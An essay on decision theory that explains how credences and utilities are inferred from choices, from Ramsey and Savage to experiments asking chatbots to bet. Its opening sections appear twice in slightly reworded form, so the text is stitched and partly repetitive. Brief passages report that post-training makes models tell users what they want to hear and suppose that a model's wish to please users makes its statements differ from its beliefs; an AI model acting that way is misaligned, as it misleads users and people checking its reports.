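# Reading credences and utilities from the choices of AI systems

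## What it means to read beliefs and desires from choices

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices depend on what it believes and values. Most textbook problems start with an agent's beliefs and values and work out which option it ought to take. Decision theorists can also work in the other direction, starting with a record of choices and trying to infer the degrees of belief and the values that best account for them. Philosophers, economists and statisticians devised several procedures of this kind for people, starting with the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926. Researchers now try these procedures on large language models, the systems that take in a text and continue it, and that underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. They want to know whether a model's bets, forecasts and choices between outcomes all come from one set of beliefs and values.

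An observer can infer very little about someone's beliefs or desires from a single choice. Suppose someone goes for a walk without an umbrella. They may doubt that it will rain, or they may fully expect rain and not mind getting wet. Both explanations fit because the choice resulted from belief and desire together, so the observer can't infer either one separately.

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, measured from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). An agent prefers one option to another when it finds the first more desirable or choice-worthy. A utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome, and the agent's preferences define it. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. According to expected utility theory, an agent should prefer the option with the highest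 expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents the walk as a table of outcomes: very comfortable (no umbrella, no rain), miserable and wet (no umbrella, rain), or merely comfortable (umbrella, any weather). Suppose one walker, Ann, values these outcomes at 10, 0 and 8, and her credence in rain is 0.1. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 for her, and taking it has 8, so she leaves it. Another walker, Ben, has a credence in rain of 0.6, but he rather likes a wet walk and values it at 7. He values the other outcomes as Ann does. For him, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 7 = 8.2, which is also higher than 8, so he leaves it too.

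We can tell Ann and Ben apart by offering them further choices. When each can choose to win a prize either if it rains or if it stays dry, Ann bets on dry weather and Ben bets on rain. To measure more precisely how likely each thinks rain is, we can offer a choice between the bet on rain and a lottery, which is an option whose outcomes have known chances. This lottery gives the same prize if a winning ticket is drawn from 100. Ann is indifferent between the two when 10 tickets win, and Ben when 60 do. This method works only if the prize is equally welcome in either weather (an umbrella would be a bad prize) and its size doesn't affect how likely rain seems.

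Lotteries measure utilities too. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, Bangkok's is 3/4. If we set them at 1 and 5, Bangkok's is 4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, and only the relative sizes of the gaps matter. So if two people or two language models each assign an outcome a utility of 4, that doesn't mean they care about it equally.

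### What a representation theorem proves

Ann's credences must obey three laws to count as probabilities. No credence is below 0. Any proposition that must be true has credence 1. If two propositions can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the credences in each. It follows that her credences in rain and in no rain add up to 1. Credences that obey these laws are called coherent.

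A representation theorem states that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, then some credences and utilities exist for which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved one in 1944 for lotteries with known chances, and it yields only utilities. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved one that yields both credences and utilities, for options whose outcomes depend on unknown states of the world. Under Savage's conditions, exactly one set of coherent credences fits the preferences, and the utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

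Some of the conditions seem undemanding. Preferences must be complete, so that the agent can compare any two options, and transitive, so that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Others are more demanding. The independence condition requires an agent to ignore whatever two options have in common, and people often don't. The French economist Maurice Allais showed this in the 1950s with choices like the following, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which one of 100 tickets is drawn. Many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many of the same people would rather have $2,500 on 33 tickets than $2,400 on 34. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference requires 0.34 times the utility of $2,400 to exceed 0.33 times the utility of $2,500, and the second requires the reverse, so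 no utilities satisfy both.

The theorem also assumes far more preferences than anyone could record. Savage's agent ranks every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world, including acts nobody can perform, such as one that ends in a wet walk even when the day stays dry. An experimenter with a few hundred answers from a language model has only a small fraction of the data the proof assumes.

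The uniqueness also holds only for agents who combine credence and utility by the expected utility rule. The philosopher Lyle Zynda made this point in 2000 with an example that Edward Elliott works through in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (2024). The example replaces every credence *b* with 9*b* + 1 and changes the rule to match. The new rule multiplies each outcome's utility by the new number, subtracts that utility once, and adds up the results. Ann's credences of 0.9 and 0.1 become 9.1 and 1.9. Leaving the umbrella now scores 81 and taking it scores 72, which are nine times the old scores of 9 and 8. The ranking of options never changes, so Ann's choices could not be evidence for one description over the other. Zynda suggested that perhaps only the order of credences is real, not the amounts, but Elliott disagrees, and I think he is right.

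## What it means to read beliefs and desires from choices

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices depend on its beliefs and values. Most textbook problems start from the agent's beliefs and values and work out which option it ought to take. A decision theorist can also start from a record of choices and look for the degrees of belief and the values that best account for them. Philosophers, economists and statisticians devised several procedures for doing this with people, starting with the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926. Researchers now try these procedures on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find out whether a model's bets, forecasts and choices between outcomes all come from one set of beliefs and values.

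An observer can learn very little about a person's beliefs or desires from a single choice. Someone who goes for a walk without an umbrella may doubt that it will rain, or may fully expect rain and not mind getting wet. The choice fits both explanations because it depends on belief and desire together.

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, measured from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). An agent prefers one option to another when it finds that option more desirable or choice-worthy. A utility is a number, defined by the agent's preferences, that represents how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. According to expected utility theory, an agent should prefer the option with the highest expected utility.

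The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a choice about whether to take an umbrella on a walk. Without the umbrella, the walker will be very comfortable if it stays dry, but miserable and wet if it rains. With it, the walker will be merely comfortable in any weather. Suppose Ann values these three outcomes at 10, 0 and 8, and her credence in rain is 0.1. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 for her, and taking it has 8, so she leaves it. Suppose Ben's credence in rain is 0.6, but he likes a wet walk and values it at 7, with his other utilities the same as Ann's. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 7 = 8.2 for him, so he leaves it too.

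We can tell Ann and Ben apart by offering each a prize and letting them choose whether to win it if it rains or if it stays dry. Ann bets on dry weather and Ben bets on rain. To measure more precisely how likely each thinks rain is, we can compare the bet on rain with a lottery, an option whose outcomes have known chances. Here the lottery offers the same prize on a draw from 100 tickets. Ann is indifferent between the bet and the lottery when 10 tickets win, and Ben is indifferent when 60 do. This method only works if they value the prize equally in either weather, which rules out an umbrella because it is more useful in rain, and if the size of the prize doesn't affect how likely they think rain is.

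Lotteries can also be used to measure utilities. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, Bangkok's must be 3/4. If we set them at 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok's is 4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, and only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful. So if two agents, including two language models, both have a utility of 4 for something, that doesn't mean they care about it equally.

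### What a representation theorem proves

Credences must obey three laws to count as probabilities, and credences that do are called coherent. No credence is below 0. Any proposition that must be true has credence 1. And if two propositions can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the credences in each. So Ann's credences in rain and in no rain add up to 1.

A representation theorem establishes that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, then some credences and utilities exist for which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved one in 1944 for lotteries with known chances, so their theorem yields only utilities. The statistician Leonard Savage proved one in 1954 for options whose outcomes depend on unknown states of the world, and his yields both credences and utilities.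 Under Savage's conditions, exactly one set of coherent credences fits the preferences, and the utilities are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit.

Some of the conditions seem undemanding. Preferences must be complete, so that the agent can compare any two options, and transitive, so that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The independence condition is more demanding because it requires an agent to ignore whatever two options have in common, and people often don't. The French economist Maurice Allais showed this in the 1950s with choices like these, in which one of 100 tickets is drawn. Many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many of the same people would rather have $2,500 on 33 tickets than $2,400 on 34. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference requires 0.34 times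 the utility of $2,400 to exceed 0.33 times the utility of $2,500. The second requires the reverse, so no utilities satisfy both.

Savage's proof also assumes far more preferences than anyone could record. His agent ranks every possible pairing of outcomes with states of the world, including acts nobody could perform, such as one that ends in a miserable wet walk even when the day stays dry. A few hundred answers from a language model give an experimenter only a small fraction of the preferences the proof assumes.

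The credences are also unique only for agents who combine them with utilities by the expected utility rule. The philosopher Lyle Zynda made this point in 2000 with an example that Edward Elliott works through in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (2024). Replace every credence *b* with 9*b* + 1, and change the rule to match. For each outcome, multiply the utility by the new number and subtract the utility once, then add up the results. Ann's credences of 0.9 and 0.1 become 9.1 and 1.9. Leaving the umbrella now scores 81 and taking it scores 72, nine times the old 9 and 8. The ranking of options never changes, so none of Ann's choices could be evidence for one description over the other. Zynda suggested that perhaps only the order of credences is real, and not the amounts. Elliott seems to be right that the numbers mean something only together with the rule that uses them. Physicists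 could likewise measure acceleration on a distorted scale and rewrite "force equals mass times acceleration" to match, and accelerations would still have amounts.

### Defining, measuring, explaining

Savage defined belief in terms of preference. On his definition, to think rain more likely than a dry day just is to prefer staking a good prize on rain. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that an agent can fit a description that isn't true of it, as a bank machine fits the description of a human teller with a tireless work ethic. In another of their examples, Sherlock Holmes takes a blow to the head and acquires the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty, but his preferences don't change. He now wants Irene Adler in danger and is confident about what would put her there, yet he still prefers the course that keeps her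 safe. Anyone who applied a representation theorem to his preferences would still assign him his old credences. The philosophers Eriksson and Hájek describe a Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes. No bet attracts the monk, so the definition assigns the monk no credences, even though the monk may be nearly certain that it is raining.

A more modest decision theorist assumes that credences and utilities exist and jointly produce choices, and asks only how to put numbers on them. Richard Bradley, in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, reads Ramsey's proof as a solution to this measurement problem. Elliott defends the same reading, which lets him say that the monk's credence is a state that would typically show up in choices if the monk began to care about something. The assumption that credences and utilities produce choices is plausible for people but in doubt for language models.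 If something else produces a model's bets, we can't use those bets to measure its credences.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* grants that the credences and utilities derived from an agent's choices need not match its actual beliefs and desires, but holds that inference to the best explanation seems to favour taking them at face value. They are then a hypothesis about why the agent chooses as it does. Sometimes another explanation is better, such as that the model is repeating a phrasing common in its training text.

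### Interpretationism

Some philosophers go further and hold that having beliefs and desires consists in nothing more than behaving in ways that beliefs and desires best explain. This view is called interpretationism or interpretivism. In *Interpretivism*, Alex Byrne finds it in the writings of Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a version for language models that they call objective interpretationism. Goldstein explained in a comment on pauldfr's Substack that beliefs and desires exist if and only if they belong to the best theory of behaviour, just as tectonic plates exist if and only if they belong to the best theory of geology. On this view, beliefs are as real as tectonic plates, and a system can have them without containing structured representations.

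An interpretationist has to deny that the story about Holmes is possible as told, because if everything Holmes would do stays the same, so does the best theory of his behaviour, and so do his beliefs. Whether this refutes the story or interpretationism depends on how much of the mind a person thinks can vary independently of behaviour, and examples alone probably won't settle that.

Another objection is that the view is too generous, since even a thermometer might seem to "believe" that it is 20 degrees. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reports Dennett's reply that the attribution counts only when it explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact would. A further objection is that the view is empty. As Bryan Wilder points out in an essay on whether language models have beliefs, any behaviour fits sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences. In the umbrella example,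 Ben might hate getting wet and think that umbrellas attract lightning. Wilder thinks we can't avoid relying on some standard of what a rational agent ought to believe in the circumstances. The interpreter supplies that standard, and a different one may lead to attributing different beliefs.

According to David Chalmers, most philosophers don't think that this kind of interpretability is enough for belief. In a passage quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025), he proposes the neutral word "quasi-belief" for whatever a system has when an interpreter can read its behaviour as belief. The experiments can go ahead on these terms, since a stable quasi-credence is useful for prediction whether or not it counts as a real credence.

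Stability is the harder problem. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) identifies the crucial question as whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. Small changes to a question can change the answer a great deal. One response, which Goldstein and Levinstein think worth developing, is that each session with a model produces a different agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation, and that what the model says differs from what it believes.

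### What a language model gives an interpreter

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "The cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every token that might come next, with a higher probability for "mat" than for "aardvark". A program uses these next-token probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how the program picks. At temperature 1, it picks each token with the probability the model assigned. Lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens more, and at 0 the program always picks the most likely one. The context window is the stretch of text that the model can take into account, including its own answer so far.

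Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust it to predict the next token across a huge body of text. In post-training, they adjust it further, commonly by having people or another AI rate its responses and pushing it towards the highly rated ones. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, remark that this makes models better at telling users what they want to hear, which is a reason to be careful with anything a model reports about itself.

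The evidence closest to decision theory is which option a model chooses. An experimenter describes two bets or two outcomes and asks the model to pick A or B. The choice usually has no actual payoff, so the model chooses only in words. Models that work as agents, editing code or using a browser, act over many steps. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that the user's prompt sets these models' goals, so the utilities an interpreter finds may just be the user's instructions.

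A model will also state a probability when asked for one. If an interpreter can take this as the model's credence, only the utility is left to solve for. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica Hullman (2026) recounts a talk about inferring models' utilities from their reported beliefs and medical decisions, in which a listener objected to the word "beliefs". The speaker answered that people's beliefs aren't clearly consistent either, and that what people report depends on how they are asked. For models, the elicitation method includes the prompt, the answer format and the sampling settings.

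Two standard checks compare stated probabilities with what happens. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the things it calls 70% likely happen, and likewise for other probabilities. A scoring rule grades each stated probability against the outcome. Under a "proper" scoring rule, a forecaster expects its best score when it states its real credence. One such rule sets the penalty at the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 then has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it states 0.7, and 0.25 if it states 0.9. A good score doesn't prove that a model would bet at the odds it states.

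Human subjects have nothing equivalent to next-token probabilities. An experimenter with the right access can ask a model "Will it rain tomorrow?" and read off the probability of "Yes" without waiting for an answer, though people dispute whether that number is a credence. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text enters the context window and changes the probabilities. The probability of "Yes" might be 0.99 after one line of reasoning and 0.02 after another.

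Experimenters can get around this by asking the same question many times, each time in a fresh context, and counting how often each answer appears. For one-token answers at temperature 1, the count just estimates the next-token probability. When the model reasons in writing first, the count averages over its different lines of reasoning. What the count means depends on whether the beliefs belong to the model, the model with a particular prompt, or the model with a whole conversation behind it. If 72 answers in 100 are "Yes", and Goldstein and Lederman are right that each conversation is its own agent, then the experimenter has polled a hundred agents, and none of them need have a credence of 0.72.

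## Ramsey's method of bets, and a language model asked to bet

Frank Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, and it was published in 1931, after his death. He wanted to show that the laws of probability are a logic for partial belief, and he thought he first had to explain how to measure a partial belief. He argued that a feeling of confidence couldn't be the measure, because people feel almost nothing about the things they are surest of. He thought a firm belief differs from a weak one in how far a person would act on it.

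The established way to measure a person's degree of belief was to offer them bets for money and find the lowest odds they would accept. Ramsey considered this sound in principle but inexact. Bradley gives Ramsey's reasons: an extra pound may matter less to someone who already has plenty, some people dislike betting or enjoy the excitement, and the offer of a bet may change the person's opinion. A money bet measures belief only if we already know what the money is worth to the bettor. Ramsey therefore proposed measuring utilities first, using a single credence that he could identify without them, and then using the utilities to measure every other credence.

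Ramsey assumed that people act in the way they think most likely to get them what they want. He knew this isn't always true, and compared the assumption to Newtonian mechanics, which physicists still use although they know it is false. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott (2017) says the assumption needs to hold only for considered preferences, those a person has after thinking the matter over while sober and not in distress.

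### From a coin toss to a credence

Ramsey's gambles have the form "A if p, otherwise B", where A and B are outcomes and p is a proposition. Suppose we try his procedure on Ann, whose employer is offering time off. Let A be a week off and B no time off, and set their utilities at 1 and 0.

We first need a proposition that Ann doesn't care about and thinks as likely to be true as false. Ramsey called a proposition ethically neutral if its truth or falsity makes no difference to how much the agent values anything else (the word "ethically" has nothing to do with morals here). Suppose a coin is about to land in an empty room. We let Ann choose between "a week off if heads, otherwise nothing" and "nothing if heads, otherwise a week off". If her credence in heads is *h*, the first gamble has an expected utility of *h* and the second has 1 − *h*, so she is indifferent only if *h* is 1/2. We only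 need to know that she prefers a week off to nothing, not how much she values it.

The coin now lets us build a utility scale. We look for something Ann would like exactly as much as "a week off if heads, otherwise nothing". Suppose this is three days off for certain, which we call C. Then C has a utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Next we look for a match for "three days off if heads, otherwise nothing". Suppose this is one day off, which we call D. Then D has a utility of 0.25. We can keep halving to make the scale as fine as we like. To extend it upwards, we look for a prize so good that Ann would like a coin toss between it and nothing exactly as much as a week off, and give it a utility of 2. One day is a seventh of a week but has a quarter of the week's utility for Ann, so counting days would have misled us just as counting pounds would.

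We can use the same coin to compare any two gaps in utility. If Ann is indifferent between "W if heads, otherwise Z" and "X if heads, otherwise Y", then W and Z together are worth as much to her as X and Y together. So the gap between W and X equals the gap between Y and Z.

With the scale in place, we can measure her credence in almost anything. Let p be the proposition that there is a dust storm on Mars today. We offer "a week off if p, otherwise nothing" and look for the sure outcome that matches it. Suppose Ann settles on D, one day off. The gamble's expected utility is just her credence in p, so that credence is 0.25. The general formula is:

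credence in p = (utility of the sure outcome − utility of B) ÷ (utility of A − utility of B)

The arbitrary zero and unit cancel out. If we had set B at 1 and A at 5, D would have been 2, and (2 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) is still 0.25.

Other stakes ought to give the same answer. "Three days off if there is a dust storm, otherwise nothing" should match something with a utility of 0.125. If Ann matched it with one day off instead, the formula would give 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5, and we could no longer say that she had a single credence in the storm. Ramsey had to assume that this doesn't happen. Elliott points out that small departures from this assumption do limited harm. If different stakes gave answers from 0.22 to 0.28, we could report that interval as her credence.

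At this last stage p need not be neutral, but if it isn't, A has to include the truth of p, and B its falsity. For example, to measure Ann's credence in rain, we must find the utility of "a week off, and it rains", not just of "a week off".

### Why the numbers obey the laws of probability

A gamble can't be better than its better outcome or worse than its worse one, so the formula never gives a credence below 0 or above 1. The gamble "a week off if p, otherwise nothing" is the same as "nothing if not-p, otherwise a week off". If its value is *v*, the formula gives *v* for p and (*v* − 1) ÷ (0 − 1) = 1 − *v* for not-p. So Ann's credence is 0.25 in a storm and 0.75 in no storm.

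The rule that the credence in "one or the other" of two incompatible propositions is the sum of their credences is harder to prove. Ramsey used gambles with three outcomes to define a conditional credence, the credence in p given q. In the simplest case, we take a gamble that pays 1 if p and q are both true and 0 otherwise, and look for the prize *x* that makes "*x* if q, otherwise 0" equally good. This *x* is the credence in p given q. The first gamble is worth the credence in "p and q", and the second is worth *x* times the credence in q. So the credence in "p and q" equals the credence in q times the credence in p given q.

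Now suppose that p and q can't both be true, and let r be "p or q". The credence in p is then the credence in r times the credence in p given r. If r is true, q is true exactly when p is false, so the credence in q is the credence in r times (1 minus the credence in p given r). The credences in p and q therefore add up to the credence in r. For example, if Ann's credence in r is 0.5 and her credence in p given r is 0.4, her credences in p and q are 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 0.5.

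Every step of the proof uses the expected utility rule, so the proof won't persuade anyone who doubts that rational people follow that rule. Bradley concedes that Ramsey hardly argues for the rule, and that this weakens Ramsey's case for probability as the logic of belief. But Bradley thinks the procedure can still measure the beliefs of someone who roughly follows the rule.

Ramsey listed eight axioms but only sketched the proof that they suffice. He said that working it out would be like calculating to seven decimal places a result that is valid only to two. Bradley completes the proof using the theory of measurement developed by the German mathematician Hölder. We can lay gaps in utility end to end like measuring rods, and anything that behaves this way can be given numbers that are fixed except for the choice of unit. Some of the axioms are more about which outcomes exist than about rationality.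 For instance, one requires an outcome exactly midway between any two others, which means there must be infinitely many. In practice, an experimenter settles for bounds on a credence. If Ann prefers the Mars gamble to an outcome with utility 0.125 but prefers one day off to the gamble, her credence is between 0.125 and 0.25.

### The 1957 experiment

Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel tried a version of the method on students and reported it in *Decision Making: An Experimental Approach* (1957). They used a die for the event with a credence of one half. It had the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three, so nobody had a reason to favour either. They tested this by swapping the syllable that won. The students could win or lose small sums of money. Because money comes in whole cents, the experimenters couldn't expect to hit exact indifference,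 so they looked for the amounts between which a student's preference reversed. Most students chose consistently enough for the experimenters to put bounds on their utilities, which were often not proportional to the money.

So the first half of Ramsey's procedure can work on people, at least for a handful of small prizes. That falls far short of ranking every outcome someone might care about.

### Is any proposition neutral?

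A student in that experiment cared about ZOJ only because of the bet. Elliott shows that this kind of dependence can be a serious problem. On Bradley's definition, p is neutral if adding p or its negation to any proposition compatible with both leaves that proposition's value unchanged. Let p be "the coin lands heads". The proposition "either the coin lands heads and I receive $100,000, or it doesn't and I get kicked in the shins" is compatible with both heads and tails, but its value changes depending on which we add, because I get the money if the coin lands heads and the kick if it doesn't. We could construct a similar proposition for any p that might be either true or false, so no such p is neutral, or even nearly neutral.

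Bradley foresaw part of the difficulty. He noticed that every proposition matters to some gamble, so he limited his definition to an agent's attitudes to propositions. He defends the method by arguing that some propositions are close enough to neutral for such an idealised theory. But Elliott's example is a proposition, so Bradley's limit doesn't exclude it. A better limit is to require neutrality only with respect to the outcomes that appear in the gambles. "A week off" and "no time off" seem to meet this requirement. Elliott accepts that this avoids the counterexample, but he sees no reason to assume that every agent has a neutral proposition even in this weaker sense. I think this objection matters more to a philosopher who wants to define credence by the procedure than to an experimenter with five prizes, who can check whether the coin affects any of them.

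Elliott's own theorem does without neutrality. Ramsey's test puts the same two outcomes into both gambles, and Elliott uses different outcomes of equal value instead. Suppose Ann would enjoy seeing the coin land heads. She might like six days off with heads exactly as much as a week off with tails, and an extra hour's work with heads exactly as much as no time off with tails. We then let her choose between these gambles:

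- six days off if heads, otherwise no time off
- an extra hour's work if heads, otherwise a week off

Each gamble offers a good outcome and a bad one. The two good outcomes are equally good, and the two bad ones are equally bad. The first gives her its good outcome on heads, and the second on tails. If she is indifferent between them, her credence in heads is 1/2, even though she cares how the coin lands.

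The theorem still assumes that enough matching outcomes exist. It also doesn't guarantee that an agent's credences are coherent. An agent could satisfy all of the theorem's basic conditions and still have a higher credence in heavy snow than in snow. Elliott counts this as an advantage, since ordinary people probably aren't coherent. It is also an advantage with language models, because an experimenter testing whether a model's credences are coherent needs a method that could show they aren't.

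### Other beliefs that fit the same choices

Even if the answers are complete and consistent, another set of credences might explain them equally well. Lyle Zynda rescaled the credences and changed the decision rule to match, and the result fits every choice that the original credences fit. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft on Elliott's website, describes a stranger case in which each credence *b* is replaced with 10 to the power *b*, so that impossibility gets 1 and certainty gets 10. The new decision rule raises each of these numbers to the power of the corresponding outcome's utility and multiplies the results, which also leaves every preference unchanged.

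Zynda concluded that an agent we can describe as having coherent credences may not really have them, unless something else, such as simplicity, singles out that description. The philosopher Alan Hájek treats that description and its alternatives as real rivals, because numbers that break the standard axioms aren't probabilities. In reply, the draft argues that the axioms govern numbers and credences aren't numbers, so the rescaled numbers express the same credences in another notation.

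Meacham and Weisberg object for a different reason. They meant their story about Holmes and Moriarty to show that preferences can fail to match beliefs, so anyone who reads credences off a representation theorem needs an extra assumption to connect the two. They argue that if this assumption is a claim about human psychology, the evidence is against it. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off a desk, and people give in to temptations they know are against their interest. If the assumption isn't an empirical claim, they think the resulting view is uninteresting. Eriksson and Hájek's monk is also a problem for the connection between preferences and beliefs, because he has beliefs but no preferences.

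Elliott answers that Ramsey's procedure measures credences on the assumption that agents have them, so nobody should have expected the theorem to prove that they do. Similarly, a theorem about how mass and velocity determine momentum doesn't prove that anything has mass.

Some alternatives differ in more than notation, because they attribute a different psychology to Ann while fitting the same choices. Suppose her credence in the dust storm is really 0.5, but she is wary of risk and weights a prize by the square of her credence that she will win it. The weight is then 0.25, so she is still indifferent between the gamble and one day off. On this account, her credences in heads and in tails are both about 0.71, since 0.71 squared is about 0.5.

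Another real alternative arises when the state of the world affects how good an outcome is. Bradley's example is hot chocolate, which is delightful on a cold evening and sickly on a hot day. Economists call such utilities state-dependent. Ignoring this dependence can make a measured credence wrong. Say a week off is worth 1 to Ann in dry weather and 0.5 in rain, no time off is worth 0 in either, and her credence in rain is 0.1. "A week off if it rains, otherwise nothing" is then worth 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to her. An experimenter who valued the week at 1 even in rain would report a credence of 0.05, half the true one.

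In Savage's theory the problem is built in, because he assumed that an outcome has the same utility in every state of the world. The draft gives a formula for what can happen without that assumption. Choose any new credences that don't rule out a state the agent thinks possible. Multiply the utility of everything that happens in each state by the old credence in that state divided by the new one. In the umbrella problem, Ann had a credence in rain of 0.1 and valued a dry walk without an umbrella at 10, a wet one at 0, and a walk with an umbrella at 8. Suppose we say instead that her credence in rain is 0.5. We then multiply utilities in rain by 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 and utilities in dry weather by 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8:

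| | Utility if dry | Utility if it rains | Expected utility at credence 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| Take the umbrella | 14.4 | 1.6 | 8 |

These expected utilities are the same as before, and they would be for any other act too. So no choice between Savage's acts could show whether Ann doubts that it will rain, or thinks rain is as likely as not but cares a ninth as much about anything that happens when it rains.

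A common reply is that we should prefer the simplest explanation. This reply is hardly needed against Zynda's rescaled credences if the draft is right that they are just another notation. It does count against describing Ann as wary, which requires an extra attitude to risk, and against describing her as hardly caring about rainy days. But the simplest account of someone's choices may not be the simplest account of everything we know about them. If Ann also tells us that she thinks a dust storm is as likely as not and that she hates gambling, the more complicated description begins to look better.

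Ramsey's procedure can also settle the rainy-day case directly, because his outcomes can include the weather. We ask Ann whether she would rather walk with an umbrella in the rain or in the dry. On the original description, she values both at 8 and has no preference. On the rival description, she values them at 1.6 and 14.4, so she strongly prefers the dry. However, this test requires us to offer her a choice of weather.

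### Stakes that nobody can pay

Ramsey imagined an experimenter who had "the power of the Almighty" and could convince the subject of it. The outcomes of his bets were nearly complete courses of the world, and Elliott remarks that no ordinary person could hold one in mind. Richard Jeffrey, whose own theory needs no gambles, objected that convincing the subject would ruin the measurement. Someone who comes to believe that tomorrow will be sunny if a coin lands heads and snowy if it lands tails has new beliefs about coins and weather, and the experimenter would be measuring those instead of the original ones.

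Bradley suggests that Ramsey's experimenter ask people to choose as if the gambles would pay, without trying to convince them that they will. People then have to reflect and report what they would prefer, so this method needs subjects who understand the question. An observer who only records choices could study even earthworms. Bradley doesn't think much is lost, because subjects still never have to put a number on a belief. People may be able to tell which of two gambles they would rather have without being able to tell whether they are 25% or 35% confident.

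People who answer questions about imaginary gambles, though, can be careless or describe themselves as bolder than they are without losing anything, whereas the students in 1957 lost money if they chose badly.

### The same procedure on a chatbot

Suppose we put Ramsey's questions to a chatbot, describing two gambles each time and asking it to pick one. If the model always picks whichever gamble comes first and we shuffle the order, it will pick each gamble about half the time and look indifferent. By Ramsey's test, it would have a credence of 1/2 that a coin will land heads, and also that the sun will rise tomorrow. So we have to record whether its choices depend on the gambles themselves or on their order.

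The method also needs prizes. A chatbot has no use for a week off, but if asked, it will still rank a week off above a day off. This may be because people do so throughout the text it learned from, in which case our scale measures the utilities of a typical human writer. The credences can still be right, because the formula works with anyone's utilities as long as they stay the same at every step. They could be wrong if the utilities change between questions, for example if the model answers the coin-toss questions like a gambler and the question about Mars like a cautious financial adviser.

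We could avoid this by assigning utilities in the prompt. We tell the model to maximize its expected number of points, then offer it a choice between 100 points if there is a dust storm on Mars and 25 points for certain. The coin tosses are unnecessary because the prompt fixes the utility scale. The model's credence is the number of certain points at which it is indifferent between the two options, divided by 100. Experimenters can learn a good deal about a model's beliefs this way, but nothing about its own utilities, because they chose the utilities in the prompt. The result is also a credence only if the model follows the instruction to maximize expected points.

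A model that reasons in writing may first state that the chance of a storm is about 25%, then multiply by 100 and compare the result with the other option. Its choice is then calculated from its stated probability, so the agreement between them shows only that the model can do the arithmetic. Asking for the choice without written reasoning makes the bet more independent evidence, but also makes arithmetic mistakes more likely.

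The model never actually gains or loses any points. Bradley's distinction between watching people choose and asking what they would prefer nearly disappears here, since a chatbot both chooses and states its preferences by producing text. We could make the stakes more real by letting the answer decide something, such as how many further attempts the model gets at a task. But then we would need to know whether further attempts are worth anything to it, so we would again have to build a utility scale.

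Ramsey's worry that the offer of a bet may change a person's opinion is more serious for a chatbot, because the offer is part of the text from which it produces its answer. An offer of "25 points for certain" might lead the chatbot to estimate the chance at about 25%. Starting each question in a fresh context removes the influence of earlier offers, but not of the current one. To find the matching payment we have to vary the offer, so we combine answers to slightly different inputs.

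The model's answers also vary when the input is exactly the same, so it's natural to treat the model as indifferent at the payment where it takes the gamble in half of the samples. If that payment is 25 points, the model may have a credence of about 0.25 and apply it with some noise. Or half of the samples may reflect a credence of 0.1 and the other half a credence of 0.4, in which case nothing in the model corresponds to 0.25.

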